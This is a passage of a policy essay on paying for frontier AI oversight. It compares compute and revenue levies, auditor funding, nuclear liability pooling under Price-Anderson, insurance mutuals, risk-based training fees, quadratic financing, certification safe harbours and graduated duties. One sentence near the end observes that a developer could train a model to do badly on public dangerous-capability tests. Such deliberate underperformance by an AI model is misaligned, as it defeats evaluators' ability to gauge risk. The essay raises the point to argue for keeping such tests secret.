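The levy by compute comes closest to charging each firm for the risk it creates, since the phone maker's model is weak. The fee by revenue does worst because it charges the phone maker for selling phones. New York avoids this problem with fantasy-sports companies, which may have to pay for their own regulation in proportion to their fantasy-sports revenue alone (*N.Y. Rac. Pari-Mut. Wag. & Breed. Law § 1408*). If the state likewise counted only AI revenue, the phone maker would owe almost nothing.

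The US nuclear regulator charges an annual fee per plant, which PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Updates License Fees* puts at about $5.55 million for each operating power reactor and $98,200 for a non-power facility in 2026. Equal fees are tolerable for power reactors because most are roughly comparable, which AI developers are not.

Fees and levies are cheap to collect, since regulators already need to know each firm's revenue and training compute. A legislature sets the charge, so a firm can't punish a strict regulator by taking its money elsewhere. But neither charge rewards care, because a developer that doubles its safeguards still pays the same amount. If five firms split a bill equally and one drops below the revenue threshold, the others' shares rise by a quarter.

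### Who should hire the auditor?

Under the Illinois audit, each large developer pays for the inspection of its own work, which follows the polluter-pays principle. It also leaves auditors the most dependent on the developers they inspect. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they examine may end up "rubber stamping", as they say happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis.

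The Illinois bans on financial ties and result-based fees help, but the developer still picks the auditor and can pick another next year. An auditor with two clients paying $2 million each would lose half its income if one left, and very few other large developers could replace that client.

Alternatively, the regulator could choose the auditors and pay them from a common pool. Suppose ten frontier developers with combined revenue of $200 billion each need an audit costing $2 million. A levy of 0.01 percent of revenue would raise the $20 million. Ashgrove, the invented developer with $520 million in revenue, would pay $52,000, and Anthropic, at its 2026 revenue rate, would pay about $3.3 million. Ashgrove would get a proper audit that it would struggle to buy alone. Anthropic would pay about $1.3 million towards other firms' audits, or 0.004 percent of its revenue.

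A pool like this could make a careless firm complacent, because others pay when its audit takes longer. Making each firm pay for its own repeat audits would mostly solve that.

Brundage and colleagues also suggest that insurers could pay the auditors, since an insurer loses money if it misjudges the risk. They recommend no particular payment model, because there is little evidence about how the alternatives perform. They propose waiting periods before staff move between auditing and industry, and a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. TechNet, a technology trade group, objected that the Illinois bill would require auditors to make subjective judgements without national standards. That objection is fair for audits of whether precautions are adequate, but weaker for audits of whether a firm followed its own framework.

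### How the nuclear industry pools its accidents

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what the owner of an American nuclear power plant owes the public after an accident and makes the whole industry share the bill. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* describes how it works:

1. Each site buys $500 million of private insurance. In 2025 the average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million.
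2. If the damage is greater, every reactor in the pool owes a share of the excess, up to about $158 million. With 95 reactors, that provides about $15 billion.
3. If a court finds that claims may exceed both layers, the owners owe up to 5 percent more, or about $7.9 million per reactor.
4. If the money still runs out, Congress must consider whether to provide disaster relief.

The shares in the second step are equal, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025), so it doesn't matter whose reactor failed.

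| Damage to the public | Private insurance | Second layer | Surcharge | Unpaid | Cost per reactor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $300 million | None | None | None | None |
| $8 billion | $500 million | $7.5 billion | None | None | $79 million |
| $20 billion | $500 million | $15 billion | $750 million | $3.7 billion | $166 million |

Owners pay in instalments. The federal rules in eCFR's *Provisions Applicable Only to Applicants and Licensees Other Than Federal Agencies* cap the charge at about $24.7 million per reactor per calendar year, so paying the $79 million would take four years. Owners must show every year that they could pay, for example with a letter of credit. If an owner doesn't pay, the commission can pay on its behalf, take a claim on its property and eventually suspend its licence.

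At Three Mile Island, insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses and reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. Claims and legal costs totaled about $71 million by the time the last case ended in 2003. Private insurers had $140 million available, so these costs never reached the shared layer.

The scheme gives victims a reliable source of money but does little to encourage reactor owners to take care. In the $8 billion accident, the owner of the failed reactor pays $79 million into the pool, the same as everyone else and about 1 percent of the damage. Because others bear most of the loss, the owner has less reason to be careful, a problem insurers call moral hazard. The industry's peer inspections and its jointly owned insurer, described earlier, do more to counter this problem. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) calls that insurer critical to the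 industry's self-regulation.

### Would a pool work for AI?

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) finds that nuclear power is the closest parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines. But the nuclear pool spreads losses over 95 reactors, while an AI pool might have five members. If each member promised up to $10 billion, they could cover a $50 billion disaster in full but only 5 percent of a $1 trillion epidemic. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) points out that insurers and victims might also dispute what counts as an AI incident, a question that seldom arises when a reactor leaks.

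*Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes a non-profit insurer that frontier developers would own together. It also suggests catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn extra interest but lose their money if a defined disaster happens. If investors demanded three percentage points of extra interest a year, regulators would learn that investors thought the yearly chance of that disaster was probably below 3 percent.

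*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, whose author works for an AI insurer, argues that developers won't form such a mutual by themselves. It recommends a legal mandate covering only catastrophic risks, and a ban on pure captives, which are insurers owned by a single policyholder. A developer insured by its own captive would still bear its own risk. The paper also lists ways in which insurers have failed elsewhere, such as underpricing policies to win customers. A mutual with no competitors would have less reason to do that, though its members might still be lenient with one another.

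Nuclear reactors below 100 megawatts stay out of the shared pool. According to the American Nuclear Society, they are covered by private funding plus up to $500 million from the government. If a legislature copied this for AI, taxpayers would insure the developers with the lightest safety duties. That would help small firms survive, but it would weaken their incentive to be careful unless the government also inspected them.

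Taxpayers play a larger part under the Paris Convention, an international agreement on nuclear liability. According to Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law, private insurance must supply at least €700 million, the country concerned €500 million and the member states together €300 million. At those minimums, public money makes up more than half of the total.

### A fee that falls when risk falls

A fee can reward care if it depends on risk. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout 2024) proposes that the government insure developers against disasters too large for private insurers and charge a fee for each large training run. Suppose experts put the chance that a run leads to a $1 trillion loss at 1 in 10,000. A fee equal to the expected loss would be $100 million. If a $30 million safeguard halved the chance, it would cut the fee by $50 million, so the developer would buy it. A flat fee would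 stay the same with or without the safeguard. Trout makes the same criticism of the nuclear industry's old government indemnity fees, which rose with a plant's power output and so didn't reward other precautions.

Someone has to estimate the risk, and the developers know the most about it but also have the strongest reason to lie. Trout would survey many experts, most of them independent, and pay a bonus to those whose answers are more common than the group predicted. If 40 percent choose "above 1 percent" when respondents expected only 20 percent to do so, everyone who chose that answer gets a bonus. People who hold a view usually expect it to be more common than others do, so respondents can expect to earn the most by answering honestly, provided that most of the others do too. The government would ignore a developer's own answer when setting that developer's fee.

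Trout's sample survey question is how likely a disaster is for a model trained with a given amount of compute, so a careful and a careless developer with equally large training runs would pay the same fee. To distinguish them, the survey would have to cover each developer's precautions, which most independent experts know little about. Disagreements among forecasters suggest that the estimates would also be unreliable, and an error of one in 10,000 would change the fee by $100 million. The fee is attractive in theory, but its cost and accuracy remain doubtful.

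### Matching what developers give to research

Trout would spend some of the fees on safety research, using a matching method called quadratic financing. Developers contribute to the projects they like, and the government tops up each project until its total equals the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If one developer gives $9 million, the government adds nothing. If three developers give $1 million each, the square roots (in millions) add up to 3, so the total is $9 million and the government adds $6 million.

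The formula favours research that helps several firms. In the second case, an extra dollar from any one of the three adds about $3 to the project, so a firm that receives a third of the benefit pays about a third of the cost of each extra dollar of funding. Lindahl's prices also match a firm's share of the cost to its share of the benefit, but with the formula nobody has to ask the firms what the research is worth to them.

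On its own, the method counts only the contributors' benefits and ignores the other people the research protects. The risk-based fee would correct this, because developers would save money whenever research reduced the danger to those people.

A developer could defraud the scheme by passing its $9 million through nine shell companies, which would turn it into $81 million, with the government paying $72 million. Developers could also agree to fund one another's projects. With so few possible contributors, officials could probably spot a shell company, but an agreement among real firms would be harder to prove. A simpler grant programme run by scientists would avoid both problems, though the scientists might know less about what developers need.

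### Protection from lawsuits

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that government authorise several private bodies to certify frontier developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Certification would be voluntary and would protect developers from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models.

If a swindler used a certified developer's model to trick a pensioner out of $50,000, the pensioner could sue the swindler, who may have vanished, but not the developer. Victims would therefore bear part of the cost of the arrangement, which is close to the reverse of Weil's strict liability.

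The more often courts would otherwise hold careful developers responsible, the more victims lose from this protection and the more developers gain. It therefore gives developers a strong reason to seek certification only when victims lose a lot. A legislature could reduce victims' losses by making certified developers pay into a fund for people harmed by misuse.

Certified developers would still have to meet the standard, but they would have much less financial reason to exceed it. Developers could also look for the most lenient certifier, as they might with auditors. Ball includes safeguards against certifiers lowering their standards to compete, and argues that competition would let people try different methods. Government would have to supervise only the certifiers, which would keep its costs down. However, a small developer that couldn't afford certification would still be exposed to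 lawsuits from which its larger rivals were protected.

New York and Illinois offer no such bargain. Neither act lets private citizens sue for violations, but both preserve existing rights and remedies.

### What large developers could share

Large developers could also contribute knowledge. Suppose a test of whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent costs $6 million to develop and $200,000 to run. Six smaller developers would spend $37.2 million in total if each built and ran its own, but only $1.2 million if a large developer shared a test it already had. The large developer would lose only any advantage it had from being the only one with the test.

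Sharing the cost also changes what a legislature can fairly ask of smaller firms. If a test costs $6 million, that is a reason to exempt a company with revenue of $20 million, but the reason is much weaker if the test costs the company $200,000.

Some sharing of safety work will happen anyway. According to an article on Mondaq, large firms' transparency documents and audits are likely to become benchmarks for the rest of the industry. A smaller firm can copy the structure of a good framework, but it doesn't get the security team that carries it out. Both state acts also let developers redact trade secrets. New York's office can adopt further reporting or publication rules, including for "sharing plans and protocols", so it might be able to require more sharing without a new law.

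Ball notes that developers who exchange information about safety work directly may run into antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors. He suggests passing the information through a third party, such as a government agency or a private governance body. A third party would also help keep tests secret. If the nerve-agent questions were public, a developer could train its model to do badly on them, and an attacker might learn something from some of them. A public institute could instead run the test for small developers without showing it to them.

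Firms may invest less in methods they have to give away, so taxpayers or the industry could pay for the most useful ones, in line with the benefit principle.

### Duties that rise with size

Nuclear insurance also shows how a legal duty can grow gradually, with both the size of a reactor and the danger to other people. Under the federal rules, a reactor of up to 10 thermal kilowatts needs $1 million of cover, and one of up to a megawatt needs $1.5 million. For many larger reactors, the requirement is $185 per thermal kilowatt, multiplied by a factor between 1 and 2 that depends on how many people live nearby. A reactor of 100 thermal megawatts needs $18.5 million in an empty area and $37 million in a crowded one.

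But the formula stops at $74 million, and a power reactor that can generate 100 megawatts of electricity needs $500 million plus its place in the shared pool. The requirement jumps at that threshold instead of continuing to rise gradually, which gives the designer of a 99-megawatt reactor a reason not to add another megawatt.

AI laws could avoid such a cliff by making payments rise smoothly. In the earlier example, duties costing $5 million a year made it better for a firm to stop at $500 million in revenue than to reach $510 million. Suppose the firm instead paid 1 percent of its revenue above $500 million, up to $5 million, and a common pool covered the rest of the cost. It would pay $100,000 at $510 million, $1 million at $600 million and the full $5 million at $1 billion, so growing would always be worthwhile.

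The larger developers would finance most of the difference, but few firms would have revenue between $500 million and $1 billion at any one time. If two firms did, each with $600 million, the pool would need $8 million a year.

Some duties, such as writing a safety framework, can't be raised in small increments. Regulators could instead phase these in over time, requiring one audit in a firm's second year above the threshold and yearly audits from its fourth. But the safeguards themselves should match the model's danger from the start.
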